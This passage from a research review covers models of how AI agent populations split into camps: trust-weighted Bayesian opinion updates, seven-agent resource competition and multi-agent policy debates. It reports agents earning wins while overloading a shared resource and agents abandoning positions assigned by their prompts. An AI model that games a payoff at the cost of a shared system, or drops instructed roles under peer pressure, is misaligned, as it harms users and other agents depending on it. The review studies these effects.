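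$$F_w = \frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial h_w} = \big(1-2\Phi(h_\mu)\big)\frac{g(h_w)}{Z}, \qquad F_\mu = \frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial h_\mu} = \big(1-2\Phi(h_w)\big)\frac{g(h_\mu)}{Z},$$

and, with $\gamma_C$ and $\gamma_V$ for the denominators of $h_w$ and $h_\mu$, the changes are

$$\Delta w_r = \sigma_e\,\frac{F_w}{\gamma_C}\,C_r x, \qquad \Delta\mu_{e|r} = V_{e|r}\,\frac{F_\mu}{\gamma_V}.$$

Exact Bayesian reasoning would give the receiver's beliefs a more complicated distribution, so the derivation replaces it after each message with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The uncertainties mostly shrink, which makes later updates smaller.

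The sign of $F_w$ depends only on trust. A trusted speaker pulls the receiver's opinion towards its own, a distrusted speaker pushes it away, and a speaker with a neutral score has no effect. The sign of $F_\mu$ depends only on whether the receiver agrees with the speaker. Agreement lowers distrust and disagreement raises it.

After a surprise, the receiver mostly changes whichever belief it held less firmly. Suppose it holds its opinion firmly and trusts the speaker moderately, and the speaker disagrees ($h_w$ = −2, $h_\mu$ = −1). Then $F_\mu$ is about 1.33 and $F_w$ about 0.21, so the receiver mostly loses trust and hardly changes its mind. Swapping the two confidences swaps the values of the two factors. Alves and Caticha describe this uneven adjustment as deciding what to blame for the surprise. When the two confidences are about equal, the receiver can't tell which belief to blame and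 becomes less certain about both.

### How agreement, trust and opinion reinforce each other

The table shows the two factors for a receiver with a mild opinion and little or no view of the speaker. A positive $F_w$ moves the opinion towards the speaker's, and a positive $F_\mu$ increases distrust.

| Trust in the speaker | Message | $F_w$ | $F_\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ($h_\mu$ = 0) | Disagrees ($h_w$ = −0.5) | 0 | +0.31 |
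| Neutral ($h_\mu$ = 0) | Agrees ($h_w$ = +0.5) | 0 | −0.31 |
| Slight distrust ($h_\mu$ = 0.3) | Disagrees ($h_w$ = −0.5) | −0.15 | +0.27 |
| Slight distrust ($h_\mu$ = 0.3) | Agrees ($h_w$ = +0.5) | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Slight trust ($h_\mu$ = −0.3) | Disagrees ($h_w$ = −0.5) | +0.18 | +0.32 |
| Slight trust ($h_\mu$ = −0.3) | Agrees ($h_w$ = +0.5) | +0.15 | −0.27 |

At neutral trust, a disagreement leaves the receiver's opinion unchanged and only raises its distrust. With the starting uncertainties of the 2026 simulations, two disagreements in a row bring $h_\mu$ to about 0.3. When the receiver hears the same disagreement a third time, its opinion moves away from the speaker's. This makes the receiver more certain of its own answer, so the next disagreement reduces its trust in the speaker by more. Two agreements instead produce slight trust, after which the speaker can move the receiver's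 opinion toward its own. A few early messages can therefore determine whether a pair ends up as allies or opponents.

Alves and Caticha isolated this feedback by simulating a class of 300 students with one teacher whose views never change. The students don't talk to each other. They start with different levels of knowledge and random levels of distrust in the teacher, and each student's grade measures how closely its weights match the subject. The class splits into students with good grades who trust the teacher and students with bad grades who don't. A student that starts capable but very distrustful can finish near the bottom, and a weak student with little distrust can finish near the top. On average, students in both groups become surer of their answers.

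The teacher in that experiment is right by design, so distrusting it is a mistake. When agents learn from each other, none of them has the correct answer, and the same rule has no correct answer from outside the group to converge to.

### Two camps without any group bias

To describe a whole population, Caticha and colleagues use order parameters, single numbers that tell which collective state it is in. Each one averages over all pairs of agents. The opinion overlap $\rho_{IJ}$ is the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, so it is 1 for identical views and −1 for opposite ones. The signed trust is $\eta_{J|I} = 1 - 2\Phi(h_{\mu,J|I})$, which runs from 1 for complete trust to −1 for complete distrust, and $\bar\eta_{IJ}$ is its average over the two directions. The first order parameter is

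$$R_{w,\mu} = \langle \rho_{IJ}\,\bar\eta_{IJ}\rangle.$$

The measure is high when agents trust those who share their views and distrust those who don't. It is also high under full consensus, because all pairs agree and trust each other. Distinguishing consensus from camps requires looking at how the pairs are distributed.

Caticha and colleagues ran the model eight times with 400 agents, 5 issues and 30 dimensions. On average, each agent heard every other agent 500 times, or 79.8 million messages per run. At the start, the overlaps between pairs of agents formed a bell curve around zero. By the end there were two peaks, one for aligned pairs and one for opposed pairs, and trust had moved to its extremes of +1 and −1. Each population had split into two camps whose members agreed with and trusted one another and distrusted the other camp. Small random differences at the start determined which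 camp an agent joined.

The split is deeper on some subjects than on others because each update moves an agent's weights only along the issues the agents discuss. With 5 issues in 30 dimensions, 25 dimensions never change, which limits how far two agents' full weight vectors can align or oppose each other. Caticha and colleagues derive this limit and find that the simulations reach it. Members of opposite camps would also still answer a question unrelated to the issues under discussion as they did at the start.

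The update rule is close to optimal for a student learning from a single teacher over a noisy channel. Caticha and colleagues argue that performing well in that setting does not guarantee a good outcome when many learners use the rule to learn from each other. The argument is sound within the model. Discounting unreliable sources is sensible, and it becomes a problem here only because each agent judges a source's reliability by how much the source agrees with it.

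### Adding an arbitrary label

The 2026 model then gives each agent one of two labels, A or B, which carry no information about any issue. Some agents are biased. When a biased agent receives a message, it misjudges how far it agrees with the speaker:

$$h_w^b = h_w + b\,\kappa_r\kappa_e,$$

where $\kappa$ is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. With $b$ = 0.5, a mild disagreement of −0.3 from an agent with the same label counts as an agreement of 0.2 and builds trust. A mild agreement of 0.3 from an agent with the other label counts as a disagreement of −0.2 and destroys trust. A negative $b$ makes agents favour the other label. Caticha and colleagues assume the bias instead of deriving it, though they cite experiments in which language models favoured members of their own arbitrary group.

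Two more order parameters track the labels. $R_{\mu,c}$ averages the product of trust and a label term, and $R_{c,w}$ averages the product of opinion overlap and the same label term. The label term is +1 for pairs with the same label and −1 for mixed pairs. The simulations covered a grid of 300 bias strengths by 300 probabilities that an agent is biased, and they produced four collective states. Each of the 90,000 grid points had two runs, each with 100 agents and 4.95 million messages.

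| Bias | Opinion and trust ($R_{w,\mu}$) | Trust and label ($R_{\mu,c}$) | Opinion and label ($R_{c,w}$) | Resulting population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or rare | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 | Two camps that ignore the labels |
| Towards own label, in most agents | Positive | Positive | Positive | The labels are the camps |
| Strong towards own label, but many agents unbiased | Positive | Positive | Near 0 | Trust follows the labels, opinions don't |
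| Towards the other label, in enough agents | Near 0 | Negative | Near 0 | No consistent camps |

In the last state, agents tend to distrust those with their own label and trust those with the other label. Three agents with the same label may all distrust each other. They can't all take opposite sides on a yes-or-no question, a conflict physicists call frustration, so the relations never settle into camps.

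When trust followed the labels but opinions didn't, running the model for longer did not lead to full alignment. The researchers extended twelve runs with 40 agents from 500 to a million messages per ordered pair, and the link between opinion and label rose only from 0.033 to 0.034, compared with 0.597 at a point where labels and camps coincide. The unbiased agents maintain a division of opinion unrelated to the labels, and this division prevents the biased agents from sorting themselves by label.

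A coarser set of runs, with 40 agents and one run per point, used 100 issues instead of 5. The four states appeared in the same arrangement, but the area where the camps match the labels was much larger because no part of the weight vectors was frozen. Caticha and colleagues also note that the oldest and simplest learning rule, in which every message changes the weights by the same amount, does not produce discrimination.

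### Single updates in a language model

All of this is based on an equation for simple artificial agents, so Caticha and colleagues tested whether a language model, gpt-5.6-luna at low reasoning effort, changes its opinions and trust in the same way when it learns from its context. They ran one experiment on each half of the rule.

In the opinion test, the model played an analyst working with an invented archive and had to say, for example, which of two canal locks opened earlier. Six records gave it a starting view, and a colleague's results on 20 earlier questions, from none right to all right, set its trust. The colleague then gave an answer. To measure how strongly the model held its view, which a yes or no would not show, the researchers added records supporting the other side until it changed its answer. They found this tipping point with and without the colleague's statement, and took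 the difference as the change in opinion. They checked 16 archives for whether the order of the options affected the answer, and 11 passed.

The design produced 550 opinion changes from 10,323 calls to the model. The change had the predicted sign in 94.7% of cases, and its rank correlation with $F_w$ was 0.90. The model's opinions moved towards those of colleagues with good records and away from those of colleagues who were usually wrong.

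To measure trust, the researchers used 20 real but uncontroversial themes, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. The model first gave its opinion. It then read up to five earlier statements by another agent, followed by a new one that strongly agreed or disagreed with its own view. Before and after the new statement, it estimated the chance that the other agent's judgement was sound. The 3,916 calls produced 712 trust changes, and 86.0% of these had the predicted sign. The changes had a correlation of 0.85 with $F_\mu$.

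The sizes of the changes fit the equations only after the researchers rescaled each experiment by one fitted constant, but the signs and correlations don't depend on that constant. The results make the rule plausible for a single message, but they don't show that opinions and trust keep changing each other in a loop, because the experiments on the two halves of the loop used different kinds of trust. In the archive, the model had a factual reason to reverse a colleague's answer, since the opposite answer is usually right when someone gets only 4 out of 20 yes-or-no questions right. In the discussions, the model judged an agent less sound because the agent disagreed with it, but nobody measured whether the model then moved away from that agent's position. The model might ignore the agent instead, in which case their disagreement would persist but not grow.

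The tests also involve one model and one update at a time. Caticha and colleagues propose testing populations of language agents next.

### What the rule implies for near-identical agents

The simulations start from random weight vectors, so a typical pair of agents disagrees on about half of all issues at first, as in the 2008 model. But copies of one AI model start out agreeing on almost everything. Caticha and colleagues didn't simulate that case, so the following is an inference from their formulas.

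Agents A and B from the earlier example put weights of 0.52 and 0.48 on safety. Suppose they start with neutral trust and the uncertainties of the 2026 simulations, and every issue has a length of 1. If issues come from all directions, the two disagree on only 2.5% of them. Agreements also change trust more than disagreements do. A typical agreement has an $h_w$ of about 0.3 and an $F_\mu$ of about −0.20, which lowers distrust. When the two disagree, both are nearly indifferent, and $F_\mu$ is at most about 0.03. They should come to trust each other within a few messages.

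Now suppose that the only issue discussed is the even trade-off between safety and speed, which A always approves and B always refuses. The first refusal has little effect on A, since $h_w$ is −0.02 and $F_\mu$ is about 0.013. But a little distrust moves A's weights slightly away from B's answer, which makes A surer and increases the effect of the next refusal. While the distrust and the shift in weights are still small, both eventually grow by about 32% with every message. After A has heard B's refusal 13 times, A's weights are about 0.84 and 0.16. If B has heard A as often, B's weights are the reverse. The two now disagree on about 38% of issues drawn from all directions, up from 2.5%.

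This result depends on starting from neutral trust. If A starts with slight trust in B ($h_\mu$ = −0.3), a single refusal from B makes A refuse too. If A starts with slight distrust ($h_\mu$ = 0.3), the same refusal makes A almost six times as firm in its approval. Whichever is stronger, trust or disagreement, tends to determine the outcome. The disagreement here is so slight that any trust stronger than about $h_\mu$ = −0.02 outweighs it.

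The speed also depends on the uncertainties. A standard deviation of 1 is about twice the size of the weights, so these agents are very unsure of their values. Agents that are surer of their weights and of each other would follow the same path in much smaller steps.

### Earlier results on starting conditions

The earlier papers support the idea that initial trust matters more than similarity. In a simulation with five dimensions and a single issue, Pereira gave 30 agents random opinions and had them all trust each other initially. The population reached consensus when this trust was as strong as the opinions, but split into two camps when it was a tenth as strong. Populations that began with distrust ended up polarized or disordered.

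Pereira also tried starting from consensus instead, with every pair's opinions positively aligned but distrust scattered at random. This is the closest the earlier work comes to a population of copies. The consensus survived only if the opinions were about 20 times as strong as the distrust. Agreement can fail because, under the update rule, an agent with a mild opinion ($h_w$ = 0.3) that hears agreement from a speaker it clearly distrusts ($h_\mu$ = 0.7) moves away from the opinion they share, with an $F_w$ of about −0.45, while its distrust falls by much less. Similar starting views are therefore not enough to maintain agreement if something else makes the agents distrust one another.

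Chance matters more when agents are sure of their first impressions. Pereira simulated two agents 100 times with an overlap of 0.5, meaning they agreed on about two thirds of random issues. One agent initially trusted the other, which distrusted it. When both were very sure of these attitudes, they could end up agreeing on everything or disagreeing on everything, and their starting opinions did not predict which. When they were less sure, the outcome followed from where they had started.

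Alves and Caticha (2021), in *Frustration, glassy behavior and dynamical annealing in societies of Neural Networks*, set aside populations with strong mutual trust as a trivial case because they typically reach consensus. Strong mutual trust may be the most realistic case for copies of a commercial model, since developers have little reason to make their own agents suspicious of each other. The 2026 paper includes a related variant in which biased agents overestimate their agreement with every speaker, regardless of the speaker's label. When this bias is strong and common enough, the population reaches consensus. A bias in the other direction leads to widespread distrust. If language models tend to read messages from other agents charitably, this variant describes them better than the main simulations do.

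Trust also mattered in the only comparison with recorded human decisions. Alves and Caticha modelled panels of three judges on the US Courts of Appeals. Each simulated judge's weights combined a shared knowledge of the law, a party line and a personal part. They compared the simulated votes with real ones in 15 areas of law, under four assumptions about how judges see colleagues appointed by the other party. The simulation resembled the real pattern only when judges trusted those colleagues from the start and were quite certain of that trust. Party differences remained, but judges who sat with two such colleagues voted more like them.

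### Earlier results on the size of the agenda

The number of issues affects how quickly a population divides and whether trust or opinions split first. In Alves and Caticha's simulations, which started with random opinions and trust, agents with few issues quickly formed two factions. They came to distrust each other before they disagreed, and their opinions then split because they learned from agents they trusted and learned the opposite from those they distrusted. With more issues, disagreement came before distrust if agents represented their uncertainty with a full matrix, but trust still split first if they used a single number.

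Having a very large number of issues to discuss delayed any division among the agents. Pereira compared 20 agents that discussed one issue with 20 that drew on two million. The first population polarized. The second had formed neither camps nor a consensus by the end of the run, and many of its trust relations were still inconsistent, with agents distrusting the friends of their friends. Such populations may settle eventually, but this can take far longer than any agent's lifetime. The 100 issues in the 2026 paper were too few to have this effect.

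Agents that do one narrow job often have a short agenda because they face the same few decisions repeatedly, while general assistants discuss almost anything. If the rule holds for language models, the narrow agents are at greater risk of dividing quickly, especially when simple software handles the easy cases and leaves them only the balanced ones. They could avoid the split by also exchanging views on routine cases, on which they agree, because each agreement would build trust before the hard cases arrive.

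## Seven small language models competing for a scarce resource

Like trust, competition for a limited resource, such as charging slots or bandwidth, can divide a population of agents. It can reward divergence directly, because an agent does best by acting differently from most of the others. In March 2026 Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, reported an experiment in which seven small language models competed for one resource and split into opposing groups. The models, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, are tiny by current standards. Johnson used them to stand in for the AI in phones, cars and drones.

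### Rules of the game

In each round, every agent decides whether to request one unit of the resource. The resource can serve a fixed number of requests per round, called its capacity, which Johnson varied from 1 to 6. If requests exceed capacity, the system overloads. In games of this type, an agent wins by requesting a unit when there is room or by not requesting one when the system overloads.

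Each agent's language model forecasts what will happen, and a disposition number $p$ determines what the agent does with the forecast. At $p$ = 1 it always follows the forecast, and at $p$ = 0 it always does the opposite. If the forecast favours a request with probability $q$, the chance that the agent makes one is

$$P(\text{request}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 0.8, a follower with $p$ = 0.9 makes a request with probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and an opposer with $p$ = 0.1 does so with probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. An agent with $p$ = 0.5 makes a request with probability 0.5, regardless of its model's forecast.

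*Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* (Johnson, Hui and colleagues, 1999) introduced the disposition number for simple artificial agents without language models. In that paper, an agent gains a point when it wins and loses one when it loses. When its score falls below a threshold, such as −4, it draws a new $p$ at random from a range around the old one, and its score resets to zero. An agent therefore keeps changing its $p$ until it wins often enough to stay above the threshold.

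Agents in the 2026 environment could also join and leave groups. Johnson could switch model diversity, learning and group formation on or off separately, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

### The split into three, three and one

With the group mechanism on, a single group of seven broke up within about 50 rounds, usually into two groups of three and one agent on its own. The agents sorted by disposition rather than model family, so a GPT-2 agent and an OPT agent that both followed their forecasts tended to end up in the same group.

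The formula suggests why the family mattered less. For example, two models might disagree somewhat, with $q$ = 0.8 and $q$ = 0.6. On these models, followers with $p$ = 0.9 make requests with probabilities of 0.74 and 0.58 respectively, and opposers with $p$ = 0.1 make them with probabilities of 0.26 and 0.42. On either model, the followers make requests more than half the time and the opposers less than half the time.

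The main runs began with the seven agents' dispositions spaced evenly from 0 to 1, which put three agents below one half, three above it and one exactly in the middle. The 3 + 3 + 1 pattern was therefore largely present before the first round, and the group mechanism only had to detect it.

Johnson also ran robustness tests with random starting dispositions. These starts drop the 3 + 3 + 1 arrangement but still scatter the agents widely. If each disposition is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, all seven land on the same side of 0.5 in only 1 run in 64. Neither the 3 + 3 + 1 start nor a random one resembles a set of copies that all treat their forecasts in nearly the same way.

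### Why groups can reduce overload

Johnson found that when the resource was scarce, model diversity and learning made overload more common, but group formation reduced it. When the resource was plentiful, diversity and learning brought overload close to zero, but group formation made it slightly worse.

The explanation rests on how much total demand swings from round to round. If the members of a group always act together, the group adds either all its members to demand or none. Let $n_g$ be the size of group $g$, let $v$ be the variance of a single yes-or-no decision, and suppose that groups decide independently. The variance of total demand $A$ is then

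$$\text{Var}(A) = v\sum_g n_g^2.$$

For groups of 3, 3 and 1, the sum of the squared group sizes is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. For a single group of seven it is 49, so splitting that group into these three cuts the variance by more than half. If all seven agents act separately, the sum is only 7.

How often the system overloads depends on average demand as well as on how much demand swings. The table gives the chance of overload if each group, or each separate agent, decides by tossing a fair coin, which makes average demand 3.5. These figures are calculated from that assumption and are not Johnson's data.

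| Capacity | Seven separate agents (sum 7) | 3 + 3 + 1, independent groups (sum 19) | 3 + 3 + 1, the two large groups always opposed | One herd (sum 49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 77% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 23% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 1% | 13% | 0% | 50% |

Compared with separate agents, independent groups show the same reversal that Johnson reports. At capacity 1, average demand far exceeds capacity, so bigger swings in demand help because demand sometimes drops low enough to fit. At capacity 6, average demand fits easily, so bigger swings hurt because only an unusual surge can overload the resource.

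The comparison between 19 and 49 also shows that groups produce smaller surges than a herd. In the coin-toss version, the herd overloads less often at capacity 1, but every overload involves all seven agents. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the damage comes from the number of overloads or their size.

Johnson places the crossover where the opposing groups first fit within the capacity. A group of three needs three places, or four if the lone agent makes a request in the same round. In the column for opposed groups, overload falls from certain at capacity 2 to impossible at capacity 4. Strict opposition would not help when the resource is very scarce, because one of the large groups would always be making requests. The reduction in overload at low capacity requires some rounds in which both groups stay away.

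### Winning while the system fails

At capacity 1, agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time, while the system overloaded 91.5% of the time. Since there was room for a request in only 8.5% of rounds, most of these wins must have come from correctly forecasting an overload and not requesting the resource.

An overload rate of 91.5% is also close to the 94% expected if each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to make a request. If each had made a request with probability 1/7, which matches average demand to the capacity, the rate would have been about 26%.

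An older result helps explain why learning doesn't fix this. In *Evolutionary freezing in a competitive population*, Johnson, Leonard and colleagues simulated 1,001 agents deciding whether to visit a bar whose capacity they didn't know. When the bar could hold more than about 75% of them, every agent ended up with $p$ above one half and stopped adapting. Many seats stayed empty, but the agents won often enough that they never reached the threshold for change. The game is symmetric, so when the bar holds less than about 25% of the agents, they should also stop adapting, but with the bar permanently overcrowded and most of them winning by staying home. With seven agents, a capacity of 1 is 14%, which is below that level. The exact threshold depends on the learning settings and seven agents is a very small group, but both games reward an agent for predicting an overload and give it no reason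 to prevent one.

### What drives the division

The language models did not learn to form factions. Johnson kept their weights frozen, so learning changed only the disposition number, and the environment's code provided the mechanism for joining and leaving groups. (Other experiments let groups form around visible labels without such a mechanism.) The agents also came from three model families, and they all competed for the same resource rather than having conflicting assigned tasks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of how groups affect a shared resource than that language models will form them.

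The 1999 model offers better evidence that competition alone can drive agents apart, though it involves no language models. In that game, an odd number of agents choose between two rooms, and those in the emptier room win. A shared record of past outcomes predicts which room will win next, and each agent follows the prediction with its own probability $p$. Although nobody programmed any grouping, the values of $p$ clustered near 0 and 1 in a simulation with 101 agents. Johnson and colleagues found that this happened whatever the initial distribution, so agents that start with nearly the same $p$ should also end up divided.

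A population of three shows why agents move away from intermediate dispositions. Suppose one agent always follows the prediction, one always opposes it, and one tosses a coin. The follower and the opposer always choose different rooms, so whichever room the coin-tosser picks becomes the majority, and the coin-tosser loses every round. The other two each win half the time. The coin-tosser soon has to change its disposition, while the agents at the extremes have less reason to.

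Individual agents keep moving between these two extremes, even though the overall distribution stays the same. The distribution alone would suggest two stable camps, but they are not quite factions in the sense of lasting subgroups.

The split also depends on the payoffs. *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game* reports that when the penalty for losing exceeds the reward for winning, agents crowd around $p$ = 1/2 instead. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo, in *Comment on "Self-Segregation versus Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game"*, replied that this crowding is far weaker than the original split and vanishes as the reward shrinks towards zero. Johnson's 2026 experiment used equal rewards and penalties, the case in which agents in the older model split.

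### Larger and newer models

Johnson writes that work with Dhwanil Mori confirmed similar behaviour in large commercial models. That work, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), covers 43 runs with three or four agents each and a capacity of 1 or 2. It tests large models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and smaller ones such as Claude 3 Haiku. With four agents and a capacity of 2, large models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and small models in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for agents tossing coins.

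Mori and Johnson also describe three "tribes" of agents, which they call aggressive, conservative and opportunistic. They identified the tribes after the runs by clustering 154 agents from all the runs on measures such as how often each agent made requests and how often it succeeded. Two members of a tribe may never have been in the same run, and agents in the same run could not communicate. The tribes are therefore types of behaviour, and do not show whether agents side with one another.

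Much of that behaviour came from the prompts. Many agents received a personality, such as "optimistic" or "cautious", and 73% of the optimists fell into the opportunistic cluster. When all three agents in a run had the same personality, overload at capacity 1 ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimists.

The comparison between large and small models is weak too. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the agents randomized their choices. The published figures are hard to reconcile as well. With four agents and a capacity of 2, every overload involves at least three agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% means the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But 19 of the 20 large-model agents in the four-agent experiments fell into the aggressive cluster, whose 42 members contributed in only 20.6% of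 rounds on average. Even if the other 23 members never contributed, those 19 could have averaged at most 46%. Unless the overload rate comes from a different set of runs, one of these numbers must be wrong.

Nobody appears to have repeated the seven-agent experiment independently. The closest later test is in *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), which also points out that the result on model size is confounded. In that test, 11 agents played the two-room game, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The agents had no disposition numbers and no mechanism for forming groups.

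A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite agents around it. When six of the 11 agents were Pro, they scored 0.33 points a round less than the Flash-Lite agents, because they tended to choose the same room and were now the majority. In that mix, the choices of any two Pro agents had a correlation of about 0.25, while those of Flash-Lite agents were almost unrelated. When all 11 agents ran on Pro, the correlation was 0.16. That is enough to multiply the variance of demand by 2.6, according to Mori and Johnson's formula $1+(N-1)\rho$ for $N$ agents with correlation $\rho$. Chong and colleagues measured 2.59. The numbers are rough because each setting had only one to three runs, but they suggest a herd of similar agents rather than two camps.

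Newer models behave the same way when they all receive the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes agents choosing between two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 each still had a job to finish. One server could take six jobs and the other two, and the agents had learned that the larger server had just recovered from a failure. In all 24 groups that had been told how recovery works, all nine agents chose the larger server, so three jobs failed while the smaller server sat unused. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a similar failure in groups of 50 GPT agents choosing between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence cautioning that others might act on the same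 routing tip, nearly all the agents chose the same road.

In both experiments the agents would have done better by splitting up, but they did not. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent in the server experiment a different number, with no instruction about how to use it, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread across the servers and completed more jobs. Johnson's agents had different inputs from the start, because they were given seven different dispositions.

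## Policy debates among copies of the same model

Agents that compete for a resource have a reason to act differently, but agents in a debate have only each other's arguments, so lasting disagreement has to come from the prompt, the model or the discussion itself. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*. They ran the same policy debate on six commercial models, using a single model for all the agents in each population.

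### The debate and its controls

Ten agents debated whether governments should subsidize electric vehicles. Each had a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, and their starting positions were spaced evenly from strongly against to strongly in favour. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the statements from the previous round, wrote a new one and filled in a questionnaire. It also saw its own recent answers.

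The questionnaire has six claims, three for subsidies and three against, which the agent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Its opinion is

$$x = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k (q_k - 4)}{3\sum_k w_k},$$

where $q_k$ is the rating, $s_k$ is +1 for claims in favour and −1 for claims against, and $w_k$ is a fixed weight. The result runs from −1 to 1. If the weights are equal, an agent that gives every favourable claim a 6 and every opposing claim a 3 scores 0.5. An agent that strongly agrees with everything scores 0, so a habit of agreeing does not count as support.

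Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues summarize a population by its spread, the standard deviation of its ten opinions. The spread is 0 when all ten opinions are the same and 0.75 when they form two equal camps at −0.75 and 0.75.

The experiment had four conditions. In the open debate, every agent heard all the others. In the silent control, the agents answered the questionnaire every round but neither wrote nor read statements. In the chosen-listening condition, each agent named the peers it took seriously, judging only by their prose, and then heard only those peers. In the group-identity condition, agents received a group label that matched their starting position, learned what each group thought and gave their own group more weight.

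### What discussion changed

Open debate brought every population closer together, reducing the spread from 0.47 to between 0.08 and 0.36. The table gives the average spread after 20 rounds. For four of the models, the figure for silence is calculated from the published difference between silence and debate.

| Model | Silent control | Open debate | Chosen listening | Group identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
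| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 5 agents converged as far in a silent control, where they didn't hear each other, as they did in open debate, so discussion explains almost none of their agreement. GPT-4.1 agents converged much less in open debate, but they drifted apart in the silent control, so discussion kept them closer than they would otherwise have been. These results suggest that convergence in open debate alone is a poor measure of how easily agents persuade each other. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended clearly further apart with discussion than without it, though they still finished closer together than they had started.

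Silent agents can drift because they keep rereading their own answers, so a slight lean in one round becomes context for the next. Over time, GPT-4.1 apparently exaggerates its persona, while Claude Opus 5 moderates its own. Many experiments on opinion change in LLMs have no silent control, so researchers may mistake this drift for social influence.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also tested which classical model best describes the open debates. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents stay partly attached to their starting views, fitted best in all five runs for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A rule that pulls agents towards the two extremes fitted Claude Sonnet 5 best, and a rule that pulls everyone towards one shared point usually fitted Gemini best. When the researchers repeated the debate with a four-day working week as the topic, the models ranked similarly by how spread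 out their agents' final views were (rank correlation 0.83), but the best-fitting rule changed for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini. How readily a model's agents converge therefore seems more stable across topics than the rule that best describes their debates.

### Agents with committed personas

The personas in those runs had firm views but no strong commitment. In another set of runs, five agents were committed supporters of subsidies and five were committed opponents. One supporter was a climate scientist who considered rapid subsidies a moral necessity. The researchers tested five of the six models.

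| Model | Spread, silent control | Spread, open debate | Agents that kept their side in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

In the silent control, every agent from all five models stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds. In the debate, GPT-4.1 and Gemini agents kept two clearly separate camps, but 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did not stay on their assigned side: 20% crossed the midpoint, and the other 20% presumably ended exactly on it. Half of the agents moved by more than 0.5, so a few easily swayed agents do not explain the collapse of the camps.

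Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call this loss of an assigned position "alignment drift", where alignment means agreement with the persona in the prompt rather than with what people intend. A developer who tested Claude Opus 5 agents one at a time would conclude that they reliably hold their assigned positions. If half of a team had to argue for caution, the developer would discover only from the team's discussions that many of those agents abandon that position.

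The average among the GPT-4.1 agents who were supporters rose from 0.67 to 0.91 during the debate. But the spread grew larger without discussion than with it, reaching 0.85, so if the discussion had any effect on these agents, it restrained them rather than radicalizing them.

### Choosing whom to listen to

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested whether agents preferred like-minded peers by comparing the peers each agent dropped with those it kept. For GPT-4.1, dropped peers were on average 0.49 further from the agent's opinion than kept peers, about a quarter of the scale. The difference was 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.17 for Gemini, and close to zero for the other three models.

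GPT-4.1 agents stayed in their camps when they chose whom to listen to, because an agent that hears only its own side adjusts towards the middle of that camp and nothing pulls it towards the other. The effect resembles a bounded-confidence model, except that the agents decide for themselves whom to ignore. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agents chose peers with little regard to their position, so they heard a fair sample of the group, which leads to roughly the same middle as listening to everyone.

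However, a preference for similar peers does not always increase spread. Claude Sonnet 5 agents also had this preference, but their spread was slightly smaller when they chose whom to listen to (0.31) than in the open debate (0.36). With five runs per condition, this difference may be due to chance.

Group identity left every population more divided than open debate did. Only the GPT-4.1 agents finished more divided than they started, at 0.58, which Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues describe as outright polarization. But the same personas reached 0.60 without discussion, so the group labels may only have cancelled the moderating effect of discussion. The evidence that group identity amplified division is clearer for the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended at 0.47 with group identity and 0.27 without discussion, and Claude Opus 5 agents ended at 0.26 and 0.14.

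### Starting from neutral

In all of these populations, the researchers had written an initial disagreement into the personas. To test whether division can arise without one, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues started all the agents at exactly 0, with personas that favoured neither side, and let them debate for 30 rounds. No population polarized. The final spread was 0.031 when everyone heard everyone and 0.027 when agents chose whom to listen to. The agents also no longer preferred like-minded peers, since their opinions hardly differed.

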